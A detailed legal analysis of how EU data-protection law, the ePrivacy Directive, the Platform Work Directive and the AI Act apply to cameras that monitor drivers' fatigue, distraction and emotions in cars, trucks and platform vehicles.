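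If the system flags the same driver on three of ten journeys, and the journeys are independent, the probability of illness rises to about 78%. A fleet portal that stores months of events under each driver's name could therefore reveal a probable illness, even if no single event does.

A momentary drowsiness estimate is probably ordinary personal data, but a stored history of estimates linked to a person can become health data. The EDPB's predecessor drew a similar line in 2015, when it advised that a step count from a single walk is unlikely to be health data if nobody combines it with other data. Even a momentary reading of heart rate or breathing is closer to health data, especially in a product that claims to detect medical emergencies. The Court has not settled the question for driver monitoring, so a cautious fleet operator should assume that its history of fatigue alerts is health data.

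This classification would have little effect on the compulsory warning. Article 9(2)(g) permits processing for reasons of substantial public interest under an EU law that is proportionate and contains safeguards, and the General Safety Regulation, with its closed-loop rule, is plausibly such a law. A fleet operator has no such law to rely on unless its own country has passed one. It could not rely on legitimate interest alone, because Article 9 does not include that ground among its exceptions.

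### Legal bases

Every controller also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, whether or not the data are sensitive. Four of them are relevant to driver monitoring, and different functions of the same camera may need different legal bases.

| Processing | Most plausible basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory warning | Legal obligation | Covers only what the warning needs |
| Log of takeover requests in an automated car | Legal obligation | Covers only the entries that the rules prescribe |
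| Cabin clips for training software | Consent | Everyone in the clip must agree |
| Music chosen by mood | Consent, or contract if the driver orders the service | Passengers have not ordered it |
| Fleet camera | Legitimate interest | Weighing safety against workers' privacy |

Legal obligation is the legal basis that best fits the compulsory warning, though imperfectly. It covers processing necessary for a duty "to which the controller is subject", and the General Safety Regulation obliges the carmaker to equip the car, not to process data about a particular driver. If the carmaker counts as the controller, the natural reading is that the duty to install the system includes the processing the system needs to work. The basis does not cover keeping clips to improve the carmaker's software.

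A contract justifies only the processing that is objectively necessary to deliver the agreed service. A driver who subscribes to mood-based music needs the car to estimate a mood, but owning a car does not require uploading face clips. Legitimate interest is more flexible. The controller must pursue a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's own interests must not outweigh it. Preventing crashes is clearly a legitimate interest, so the question becomes whether the processing is necessary, for example whether an alert inside the cab would work as well as a video sent to a manager. Employees' consent is seldom valid because their employer has power over them.

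### Reading data from a connected car

A separate rule often requires consent where the GDPR alone would not. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, requires anyone who wants to store information on a user's terminal equipment, or read information already stored there, to get prior consent. The EDPB regards a connected car as terminal equipment because it is linked to a public telecommunications network. A standalone alarm with no such link does not qualify.

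The consent rule in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive has two exceptions. One covers access for the sole purpose of transmitting a communication, and the other covers access strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested, such as navigation. Improving a carmaker's detection software fits neither exception, so uploading cabin clips for that purpose needs consent even if the carmaker has a good argument for legitimate interest under the GDPR. *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Connected Cars Focus on Data Protection by Design* (Zanfir-Fortuna and Colbert, 2020), a commentary on the 2020 draft, identifies the role of Article 5(3) as one of the draft's key points.

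Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive protects the device, so it applies whether or not the information is personal. A carmaker would therefore still need consent to read gaze data from the driver's car, even if the car stripped every identifier before sending them and the carmaker argued from *EDPS v SRB* that the GDPR did not apply to the result.

The GDPR normally allows a controller to reuse data for a new purpose that is compatible with the old one, but the EDPB rejects this for data obtained under Article 5(3) and requires fresh consent or a specific law. In its example, a company that collects driving data for maintenance may not pass them to an insurer to build driver profiles without the user's consent.

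Applied literally, Article 5(3) would require drivers to consent to a warning that the law makes compulsory, because the carmaker's software briefly stores eyelid readings on a connected device and the driver has not requested the service. A more sensible reading is that the rule is aimed at parties that place information on a device or extract it from outside, which nobody does in a closed loop.

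### Consent from a second driver or a passenger

Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The EDPB adds that a seller may not bundle consent with the contract to buy or lease a car. Consent works tolerably for an owner who sets up a new car and reads the screens. It does not cover the owner's partner, who may drive the car without having seen those screens, or someone who rents the car, borrows it or buys it second-hand.

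A car could ask every driver separately for consent, but it would first have to know who is driving. If it recognises faces, it processes biometric data and needs explicit consent for that as well. Otherwise it must ask at every start, and drivers will soon tap "accept" without reading. Personal keys or a choice of profile on the screen avoid biometrics but fail when people share a key. The EDPB favours a profile system that stores known drivers' privacy preferences. This leaves occasional drivers unprotected unless uploads are off by default.

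Passengers have even less control. A wide-angle camera may film the person in the next seat, who has no profile and may not notice the lens, and an upset child in the back seat cannot give informed consent to an upload. A passenger who refuses may have to get out, so it is doubtful that any consent is freely given. Consent may also come too late, because a camera that saves video around a crash has already filmed the passenger before anyone can ask.

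The EDPB proposes standard icons or a light in the cabin to tell passengers about data collection, but a notice does not amount to consent. A more convincing solution is for the software to crop each frame to the driver's seat before anything else happens, so that the controller never holds images of passengers. If this is impossible and no other legal basis is available, the EDPB's reasoning implies that the controller must not collect the footage.

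### The proposed changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes are not yet law. The member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, after which the two institutions can negotiate. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to a count by the privacy organisation noyb (*Ranking*, 2026). In November 2026 a coalition of civil-society groups, unions and researchers urged legislators not to weaken fundamental rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

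The most contested change is to the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted to add to Article 4(1) that information is not personal for an entity that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This resembles *EDPS v SRB* but goes further on later recipients. In the Scania case, the Court had held that the VIN can indirectly become personal data for a manufacturer that passes it to someone able to identify the owner. Under the Commission's wording, a camera supplier could treat coded gaze data as non-personal even when passing them to such a recipient.

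The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition should state what personal data are, not what they are not (IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). The Council has sided with them. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it would keep the present definition and add rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. If that version is adopted, the above analysis of the supplier's data will change little.

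The proposal would also add an exception to Article 9 allowing biometric verification if the data, or the means of verification, are under the person's sole control. This would help a car that checks the owner's face against a template stored in the vehicle, provided that the carmaker cannot read the template. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* reports that the EDPB and the EDPS welcomed it. The exception would not lift the separate ban on using biometric data in the distraction warning. The proposal leaves the definition of health data unchanged, so the dispute about drowsiness scores would remain open.

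The package would also make it easier to train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Carmakers could then argue more confidently for training drowsiness detectors on cabin clips, but they would still have to get the clips out of the car, which Article 5(3) governs. The Commission proposed to move the rules on personal data in devices into the GDPR and waive the need for consent in four situations (Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*). Rudl reports that the Council prefers to keep the ePrivacy rules and add exceptions, including for access needed to provide a service, measure audiences or secure the user's device. A carmaker could use the security exception for a software fault that exposes the car to hackers, but using it for a camera that misclassifies tired eyes would be hard to justify.

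## GDPR duties and their enforcement

A controller with a legal basis must still meet the GDPR's other duties, which determine how much data it may collect, what it must tell people and how long it may keep the data. In driver monitoring, most of these duties are easier to meet with software that analyses images inside the vehicle and deletes them at once than with cameras that save clips for an employer, a platform or a carmaker.

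### Purpose, minimisation and accuracy

Article 5 requires a controller to specify its purposes before it collects data, and to collect only the data necessary for those purposes. A haulage company that films drivers to prevent fatigue crashes may not later search the footage for drivers who smoke in the cab, unless it can show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

At a workshop for the vehicle industry held by France's data-protection authority, CNIL, in June 2025, a transport operator said that insurance brokers almost always asked for its camera recordings. The operator refused because it saw no legal basis for sharing them, but the requests continued, according to CNIL's *Compte rendu du deuxième atelier de travail sur les caméras embarquées* (2025).

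How much data minimisation allows depends on the purpose. Warning a driver requires each image for a fraction of a second, while investigating a near miss requires a short clip. *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, a decision by Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), describes a bus camera called DriveCam that saves the 8 seconds before an event and the 4 seconds after it. Ten events in a nine-hour shift would produce 120 seconds of saved video, or about 0.4% of the shift.

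Saving only event clips reduces the volume of data but does not limit how long the device keeps them. Operators told CNIL that some devices hold up to 96 hours of images so that staff can collect them at the end of the week, and that footage can stay on a device longer if the vehicle goes in for repair. A compliant system overwrites its buffer continuously, saves only the moments around a defined event, and deletes the clips on a fixed date even if nobody has collected them.

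Training detection software is harder to reconcile with data minimisation. Carmakers at the workshop said they needed to keep images for several years and that blurring people could bias their algorithms. They were discussing road-facing cameras, but the problem is greater in the cabin because a drowsiness detector cannot learn from blurred eyes. A carmaker can still reduce the data by cropping out passengers, saving only doubtful detections and using footage from paid volunteers.

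Article 5 also requires accurate data. EU law limits truck drivers to 90 hours of driving in two weeks. Euro NCAP recommends no more than one false drowsiness alert every two hours, so a system that only just met that recommendation could produce about 22 false alerts per driver per week. An employer that stored each alert as a fact about the driver would quickly accumulate false records. Data can also be attributed to the wrong person. In an Italian case about satellite tracking of trucks, Garante Privacy (2025), the country's data-protection authority, found that the system displayed the employee assigned to the vehicle, who was not the person driving it.

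### Notices to drivers and passengers

Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from people must tell them at that moment who it is, why it wants the data, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them. Article 14 allows up to a month when the data come from another source. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 13 applies to body cameras, rejecting the argument that people who are merely filmed do not supply data (Lewis Silkin's *A CJEU holiday gift*, 2025). The Court feared that applying Article 14 would permit hidden surveillance, but it accepted layered notices, with the main facts on a sign and the details on a website or in print (BABL AI's *EU Court Rules Body-Worn Camera Data on Public Transport Triggers GDPR Transparency*).

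The same approach would suit a vehicle, where a symbol at the door can tell passengers that a camera is recording and who runs it, and a code beside it can link to the full notice. Employers should also inform each employee individually. CNIL expects this, according to FNTR's *Document de compilation des réponses et observations de la CNIL* (2025), which a joint committee of French hauliers and unions compiled from the authority's answers to their questions. The Spanish bus company in the DriveCam case had sent 93 employees a letter and collected their signatures.

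Carmakers that upload cabin clips have a harder task with people who borrow or rent the car. French rental firms avoid the problem by switching off the cameras built into some of their vehicles, according to CNIL's *Compte rendu du premier atelier de travail sur les caméras embarquées* (2025).

### Access, correction and erasure

Article 15 entitles drivers to a copy of their data, including clips, alerts and scores. Article 16 lets them have errors corrected, and Article 17 lets them demand erasure, for instance once the controller no longer needs the data. A controller may refuse erasure if it needs the data for a legal claim, so a driver cannot have a crash clip deleted while fault is in dispute. Many cameras delete footage within days, but a controller normally has a month to answer a request, so the controller should save a clip as soon as a driver requests it.

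Under Article 11, a controller that no longer needs to identify a person does not have to keep identifying data just to answer access requests. A closed-loop warning system may therefore continue to delete its measurements immediately.

The duties are harder to reconcile when an employer installs a system but may not view its footage. French hauliers asked CNIL how they could then check accuracy or answer requests. CNIL replied only that an employer may not restrict or remove an employee's right of access (FNTR). The hauliers had suggested a sensible solution, giving drivers direct access to their own recordings and encouraging them to report mistakes.

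### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A chime in the car has no such effect, and the driver decides how to respond. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, confirmed this view in a letter to a member of the European Parliament, citing the compulsory distraction warning as an example of a human making a decision with help from a machine (Talus, 2025, *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment*).

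Article 22 applies if fleet-scoring software suspends a driver or cuts a bonus after three fatigue alerts. The employer then needs one of three justifications: necessity for the contract, a specific law or explicit consent. In most cases it must also let the driver obtain human intervention, explain what happened and contest the decision. A manager's approval does not necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, on credit ratings, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A manager who always follows the camera supplier's ranking would be in a similar position to a bank that always follows the rating. A compliant system requires a reviewer who watches the clip and can, and sometimes does, overrule the software.

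### Design, security and impact assessments

Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems and to make the least intrusive settings the default. For a private car, this means processing images on the device and keeping uploads off until the driver turns them on. For a truck, it also means using a lens narrow enough to exclude the bunk and stopping the camera during the driver's breaks.

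Article 32 requires security that matches the risk. A fleet operator should encrypt clips on the device and during transfer, give each analyst a personal login and record who opened which clip. The GDPR also restricts transfers outside the EU. DriveCam stores its images on servers in the United States, and the Spanish bus company relied on the European Commission's 2023 decision that certified American companies protect data adequately (AEPD). If a clip leaks, the controller must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak.

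A controller must carry out an impact assessment under Article 35 before it starts any processing likely to create a high risk for people. Guidelines endorsed by the EDPB list nine criteria for high risk and say that processing that meets two of them normally requires an assessment. Fleet cameras usually meet at least three, because they monitor people systematically, the drivers are employees with little power to refuse, and the technology is fairly new.

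The assessment must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, and the evidence for this is mixed. Michael Praxenthaler, a traffic psychologist at the insurer Allianz's technical centre, says field studies show an improvement in where drivers look, but nobody has yet demonstrated a lower crash risk in real traffic (Knauth's *Automobilindustrie* (2026)). One French haulier estimated that on-board technology had cut its accident costs by about 30%, according to FNTR's *Les caméras embarquées à bord des véhicules professionnels* (2025), but this figure does not separate the effect of the alert in the cab from that of the stored video. An employer that wants to keep video needs evidence of the video's own effect.

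### Consent and national law at work

The EDPB considers employees' consent to monitoring unlikely to be valid because an employee who refuses a camera may reasonably fear the consequences, though it allows for cases in which refusing would not harm them. CNIL is stricter about cab cameras. When French hauliers asked whether consent could be valid if the employer promised not to discipline anyone and rewarded those who agreed, CNIL said it could not (FNTR).

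German courts have reached a similar result. An employer had filmed a worker permanently, and the worker's contract allowed data processing for the purposes of the employment. The regional labour court in Hamm held the clause ineffective because he had not agreed to it freely, and awarded him €15,000 (heise's *Employee receives 15,000 Euro compensation for permanent video surveillance*). Although few people could open the recordings, the court regarded the extent and duration of the filming as a serious intrusion in itself (Heuking, 2025). The worker was not a driver, but the reasoning applies equally to a camera that records a whole shift in a cab.

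Article 88 allows member states to adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or collective agreement, provided that the rules protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights. In 2023, in a case about live-streamed lessons in Hesse, the Court of Justice held that a national rule that merely repeats the GDPR does not qualify as more specific. In December 2024 it added that agreements between employers and works councils must also meet the GDPR's general conditions, including necessity.

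National procedures still differ. In Germany the works council must agree to technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour. Italian employers need an agreement with the unions or a permit from the labour inspectorate. French law requires restrictions on employees' rights to be justified and proportionate, while Spanish law explicitly allows employers to use video and location data for supervision if they inform staff beforehand. A company that runs the same camera in several countries needs to check each country's rules.

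### What regulators accept in the cab

CNIL has taken the most detailed position on cab cameras. In November 2024 it issued guidance on AI cameras in freight vehicles, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued CNIL guidance on CNIL guidance on AI-powered cameras in passenger compartments*, and it later answered questions from the industry. It accepts only legitimate interest as a legal basis for these cameras.

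| Feature | CNIL's position | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Camera focused on the driver's eyes that warns of drowsiness | Not prohibited | Answers to hauliers, 2025 |
| Wide-angle view of the cab | Refused | Reply to one company |
| View of the bunk | Problematic | Answers to hauliers, 2025 |
| Images, times or locations kept after the alert | Not allowed as a rule | Guidance, 2024 |
| Named data used to correct one driver | Not allowed | Answers to hauliers, 2025 |
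| Group statistics that cannot be traced to a driver | Allowed | Answers to hauliers, 2025 |

The guidance allows some access to images for training, but only in jobs with an especially high accident risk, such as full-time transport of dangerous goods. This is hard to reconcile with the later refusal to let employers act on an individual driver's data. CNIL's position on discipline is also unsettled. It approved one company's driver monitoring on condition that the data not be used for discipline (FNTR), but told the hauliers in June 2025 that discipline was mainly a matter for other administrations.

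CNIL's guidance is not binding, but an employer that departs from it must be able to justify doing so with objective, verifiable evidence. The hauliers described a system that films whenever the truck exceeds 8 km/h but uploads images only after an event such as harsh braking. CNIL replied that a camera which constantly films a person's gestures is continuous monitoring, and it declined to set an acceptable duration (FNTR). On this view, uploading only event images does not make a system lawful if the camera films constantly, which could affect many products.

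Spain's authority reached a different result in the DriveCam case. A complaint in April 2024 alleged that the system was really a surveillance tool, recorded sound and sent images to the United States. The company replied that it did not record audio, deleted images within a month unless they showed an offence, and used the clips mainly for safety and training. However, it had told staff that it might discipline them for misconduct caught on a clip and might show drivers how their performance compared with their colleagues'. The authority closed the case without a sanction (AEPD). This was only one complaint against one company, but CNIL would probably have objected to several of these features, so where a bus company operates can matter as much as which camera it uses.

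French hauliers have a reasonable objection to the strict approach. If group statistics show frequent drowsiness at one branch, they argue, the company must identify the drivers concerned to send those with sleep apnoea to a doctor. A chime in the cab does not treat the illness. It would be less intrusive to offer medical screening to everyone at the branch and let drivers take their own alert history to the company doctor, without the manager seeing it.

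### Platform drivers

Couriers and ride-hailing drivers gain further protection from the Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, which member states had to transpose by 2 December 2026. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website using automated monitoring or decision-making, and it protects the self-employed as well as employees. Under Article 7, even with a worker's consent, a platform may not use such systems to process any personal data on the worker's emotional or psychological state, infer the worker's health, collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work, or identify someone by comparing biometric data with a database.

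A platform clearly breaks the rule if it uses a camera to rate a courier as "stressed" or "angry". It is less certain whether the rule covers drowsiness, which is largely a physical state. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work excludes fatigue, but the directive contains no such exception. Distraction is more likely to be covered, since attention is psychological in the ordinary sense, although a record that a driver looked at a phone for four seconds describes only behaviour. Storing fatigue alerts also risks breaching the ban on inferring health. A platform can avoid all these questions if the vehicle warns the driver and sends the platform nothing.

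A directive binds states, so a courier cannot rely on it directly against a private platform in a country that has missed the deadline. Data-protection authorities will enforce these rules and can impose the same maximum fines as for the most serious GDPR breaches. BDO, an accountancy firm, reports that Spain's authority was preparing for this role during 2026.

The GDPR already covers some driver monitoring. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy, €5 million. According to the law firm CMS, the company collected location data even when its app was inactive, and used software to evaluate couriers without letting them obtain human review or contest the result.

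### Decisions on cameras in vehicles

No data-protection authority appears to have decided a case about a compulsory distraction warning. The published decisions concern cameras and trackers that companies chose to install.

The case against Taksi Helsinki is the closest to one about fleet cameras. The taxi company recorded sound and video in its cars without first assessing the risks, and it informed customers poorly (EDPB's *Finnish DPA imposes administrative fine for several deficiencies in personal data processing* (2020)). In May 2020 the Finnish data protection authority fined it €72,000 under Articles 5, 6 and 35. Enforcement Tracker's *Taksi Helsinki* ranks this as the 575th largest of 3,059 GDPR fines. In January 2023 the company gave up responsibility for the cameras and left each taxi business to organise its own (Taksi Helsinki's *Recording camera surveillance*). The duties then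 passed to many small firms, which are harder for an authority to supervise than one large company.

The best-known fine against a carmaker concerned cameras that filmed the road. In July 2022 the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a test car for a driver assistance system. The car lacked the camera signs required to inform other road users under Article 13 (Letslaw's *Volkswagen fined 1.1 million euros for using a vehicle with cameras*). Volkswagen also had no data-processing contract with the firm that carried out the drives, had not done a data protection impact assessment and had not fully documented its security measures. The authority did not object to the test drives themselves.

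Location tracking has led to similar decisions. The Italian haulier mentioned above continuously recorded the position, speed and mileage of vehicles driven by about 50 employees, which Italy's data protection authority found went beyond what the labour inspectorate had permitted (ANCE's *Garante privacy* (2025)). Finland fined the water company Kymen Vesi €16,000 solely for tracking employees' vehicles without an impact assessment (Enforcement Tracker's *Kymen Vesi Oy*), and a Luxembourg employer paid €2,800 for tracking service vehicles unlawfully (Ius Laboris' *Tracking service vehicles in Luxembourg* (2021)). A driver-facing camera is more intrusive than a tracker, so the same failures would weigh more heavily against a fleet that installed cameras.

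### Fines, complaints and damages

Article 83 sets two maximum fines, which depend on the duty that the company breached and on T, its worldwide annual turnover:

Articles 25 to 39, including design, security and impact assessment: the higher of €10 million and 2% of T

Articles 5 to 7, 9 and 12 to 22, including the basic principles and individual rights: the higher of €20 million and 4% of T

In both cases the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A haulier with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined up to €20 million for unlawful filming, and a carmaker with €150 billion up to €6 billion. Actual fines are far lower because they must be proportionate. Volkswagen was fined €1.1 million, about 0.0004% of the group's 2021 turnover of roughly €250 billion, for breaches that the authority considered minor. Authorities can also order a company to stop processing,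 which may cost a fleet operator more than the fine.

Drivers and passengers can complain to a data protection authority free of charge under Article 77, or have a non-profit organisation do it for them. For a company that operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally leads the case.

People can also claim compensation under Article 82. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that claimants must prove damage beyond the infringement itself, but that distress counts, however minor. The award in Hamm shows that long-term filming can bring substantial compensation. A private driver whose car uploaded a few seconds of gaze data would have more trouble proving harm and could expect little money, so individual claims are unlikely to deter a carmaker.

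### Breaches inside a closed loop

Germany's federal data-protection commissioner was satisfied with the rules for the distraction warning when they took full effect in July 2026. A spokesperson cited the ban on sharing the data with third parties and the requirement to delete it immediately (Al Bayan, *كاميرات تراقب السائق داخل السيارة*, 2026, citing the news agency dpa). The spokesperson added that the data-protection authorities of the German states can check compliance and take coercive measures against serious breaches (Knauth). The statement is not evidence that any authority has inspected a car.

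Earlier breaches came to light because somebody could see them or knew about them. Austrian police noticed the cameras on Volkswagen's car during a traffic check near Salzburg, and the Taksi Helsinki investigation began with an anonymous tip (Borenius (2020)). A driver would not notice an upload from a private car. If the driver asks the carmaker for a copy of the data, the carmaker will say that none exist, and the driver cannot tell whether this is true. Modern cars also send encrypted data for navigation, maintenance and software updates, and a few gaze records would be hard to find among them.

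Article 5 of the GDPR requires the controller to prove that it complies, and Article 58 lets an authority demand documents and gain access to equipment. But an authority needs a reason to choose a particular vehicle model and staff who can analyse its software. CNIL excluded systems required by vehicle-safety law from its 2025 workshops on vehicle cameras because specific rules already govern them (CNIL), although it regards the GDPR as the general law for them too. The approval tests do not examine data flows. Unless an authority opens an inspection on its own initiative, a breach will probably emerge only through an insider, a security researcher who takes a camera unit apart, or a leak of images that should have been deleted.

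## How the AI Act classifies driver monitoring

The AI Act prohibits some practices, allows high-risk systems only under strict conditions, requires a notice for certain others and leaves the rest almost unregulated. The tiers can overlap, since a system that reads emotions may be high-risk and also require a notice. Because classification depends on a system's intended purpose, two vehicles with identical cabin cameras can end up in different tiers. The compulsory distraction warning is a high-risk system, but hardly any of the high-risk rules apply to it directly.

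The European Union adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus package that concerns AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The most detailed guide to classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared in May, before the amendment. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

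The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, such as a prediction or a decision. Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules people have written. Camera-based monitors almost always qualify as AI, because a trained model finds the face and eyes in each image. A drowsiness warning based on steering might fall outside the Act if engineers set all its thresholds by hand.

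### Emotion recognition at work

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling a system for this purpose as well as using one, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine exceeds the GDPR's and is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

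A truck cab or delivery van is the driver's workplace, so a fleet camera that labels drivers "irritable" from their faces to help a manager judge how they treat customers breaks the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. Calling the label an attitude rather than an emotion does not avoid the ban, because the European Commission regards software that detects an angry attitude from biometric data as emotion recognition.

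The safety exception is harder to apply. A supplier could argue that angry drivers crash more often, so detecting anger serves safety. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission interprets the exception narrowly. It accepts the protection of life and health as a safety reason, but not the protection of property, and it rules out general monitoring of stress at work. By that standard, a system that warns a driver during an outburst of anger might qualify, but one that compiles a stress record for each driver would not.

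The exception lifts only the ban, so a system that qualifies for it is still a high-risk emotion recognition system, according to the European Commission. The Platform Work Directive's own ban, which applies to delivery platforms, has no exception for safety.

The ban protects workers but not the customers they serve. The European Commission treats call-centre software that infers customers' emotions from their voices as high-risk rather than prohibited. By analogy, a taxi firm could use a camera to estimate passengers' moods, subject to the high-risk rules, as long as the software did not also assess the driver.

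The ban on inferring emotions in the workplace is hard to apply to some company cars. Suppose an employer buys its sales staff a car that adjusts the cabin lighting to the driver's mood. Read literally, the ban applies, because the employer is using AI to infer emotions in a workplace for neither medical nor safety reasons. But the ban is meant to address the power that employers have over their staff, and here the employer learns nothing from the system. A carmaker can avoid the question by letting fleet customers disable the function permanently.

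### Why fatigue and distraction are not emotions

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Recital 18 lists examples such as happiness, anger and shame. It excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue, including systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. An eyelid that stays closed is fairly direct evidence of fatigue. Emotions are harder to infer. The European Commission notes that people express them differently across cultures and situations, and that even the same person does not always express them the same way.

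The reference to accident prevention is part of an example, so it does not limit the exclusion. If a haulier used fatigue scores to calculate bonuses, the software would still not count as emotion recognition. The haulier would have to check the rules on managing workers instead.

Recital 18 does not mention distraction, but it also excludes the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. A driver's glance at a phone is such a movement. The European Commission reaches the same result in its example of a car system that tracks posture, facial expressions, eye closure and gaze to detect when a driver loses focus, then alerts the driver or stops the car.

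That example describes such systems as "not considered high-risk", but it appears in the part of the guidelines on emotion recognition, so it applies only to whether a driver monitor is high-risk because of emotion recognition. The same monitor may be high-risk as a safety component of a vehicle or as a tool for managing workers.

The classification depends heavily on the label that the software assigns. In another of the European Commission's examples, a system for game developers tracks players' posture, facial expressions, eye closure and gaze, the same inputs as in the car example. It counts as emotion recognition because it uses them to measure excitement or frustration.

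The word "intentions" could bring driver assistance software under the definition if it predicts from head and eye movements that the driver is about to change lanes. That is literally an inference of intention from biometric data, and the European Commission wants the concept of emotions or intentions interpreted broadly. But lawmakers probably did not have lane changes in mind, and a court could reasonably limit the definition to intentions that reveal something about a person's inner life.

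### Biometric data without identification

Article 3(34) of the AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require that the data can identify somebody. The European Commission counts eye tracking and heartbeats among the characteristics that can yield such data.

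| Data | Under the GDPR | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Template for recognising the owner's face | Biometric data | Biometric data |
| Gaze angles and eyelid opening | Ordinary personal data | Biometric data |
| Heart rate from the seat or steering wheel | Ordinary personal data or health data | Biometric data |
| Speed and harsh braking | Ordinary personal data | Not biometric data |

The AI Act's wider definition of biometric data matters because software can judge that a face looks angry without identifying the person. With the GDPR's definition, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the AI Act. Under recital 14, readers should interpret the term in the light of the GDPR's definition, which supports a narrower reading. But the same recital mentions emotion recognition as a use of biometric data, which makes sense only if the definition extends beyond identification.

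Processing biometric data does not by itself trigger any duty under the AI Act, but the Act's different definition of the term still matters for documentation. A carmaker that describes its distraction warning as free of biometric data may be right under the GDPR and the type-approval rules but wrong under the AI Act.

The AI Act's definition of biometric data still requires personal data, so the doubts about whether closed-loop data is personal apply here too. If a mood estimate related to no identifiable person, it would not be biometric data, and the software would not be an emotion recognition system. This argument for exemption is as weak here as it is under the GDPR.

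A car may also recognise who is driving. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. It excludes verification, which checks that somebody is who they claim to be, so a car that only compares the driver's face with the owner's stored template falls under this exclusion. A car that chooses between the stored profiles of several family members is technically identifying one of them, but the identification is hardly remote, because they have all enrolled and sit down in front of the camera.

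### Safety components

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in Annex I, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment before sale.

A safety component is a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The 2026 regulation kept this wording and added that a part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply if the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

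Lawmakers wanted to narrow the category because they thought the old definition could cover too many systems. The change makes little difference for driver monitoring. The distraction warning, the drowsiness warning and the availability monitor are all meant for safety, so they are safety components if they use AI. The General Safety Regulation defines the distraction warning as a system that "helps the driver", which sounds like user assistance, but it helps by preventing crashes.

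The second part of the definition, on failure, leads to the same result for availability monitors. If a monitor wrongly reports that the driver is awake, the car may hand control to someone who is asleep. The argument is weaker for warnings. The European Commission counts missed detections as failures, and regards people as endangered when a failure prevents a protective response. But a driver whose alarm fails to sound is not obviously worse off than the driver of an older car without one, unless they have come to rely on the alarm. This doubt does not affect the classification if the warning has a safety purpose, because that purpose is enough to meet the definition.

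Software that chooses music to suit the driver's mood meets neither part of the definition, because its purpose is not safety and a bad song choice harms nobody. The European Commission gives a similar example of a connected toy that recommends music.

Type approval should satisfy the condition on third-party assessment, because a public authority and its technical service examine the vehicle before sale. Article 6(1) does not mention type approval, but listing vehicle law in Annex I would have been pointless if type approval did not count.

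### High-risk but mostly outside the Act

Annex I has two sections, which lead to very different results. Section A lists laws on products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. Section B contains mainly transport laws, including the general type-approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, and the General Safety Regulation. High-risk systems in Section A products must meet the AI Act's requirements in full. For high-risk systems in Section B products, Article 2(2) limits the Act to a short list of provisions:

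| Provision | Subject |
|---|---|
| Article 6(1) | Classification as high-risk |
| Article 60a | Tests in real traffic that member states may allow |
| Articles 102 to 112 | Amendments to other laws, transitional rules and reviews |
| Articles 57 to 59 | Supervised test environments, once vehicle law has integrated the high-risk requirements |

Recital 27 of the 2026 regulation describes Section B systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the AI Act. Lawmakers chose this approach because vehicles already go through a demanding approval procedure, and a second one would duplicate much of the work.

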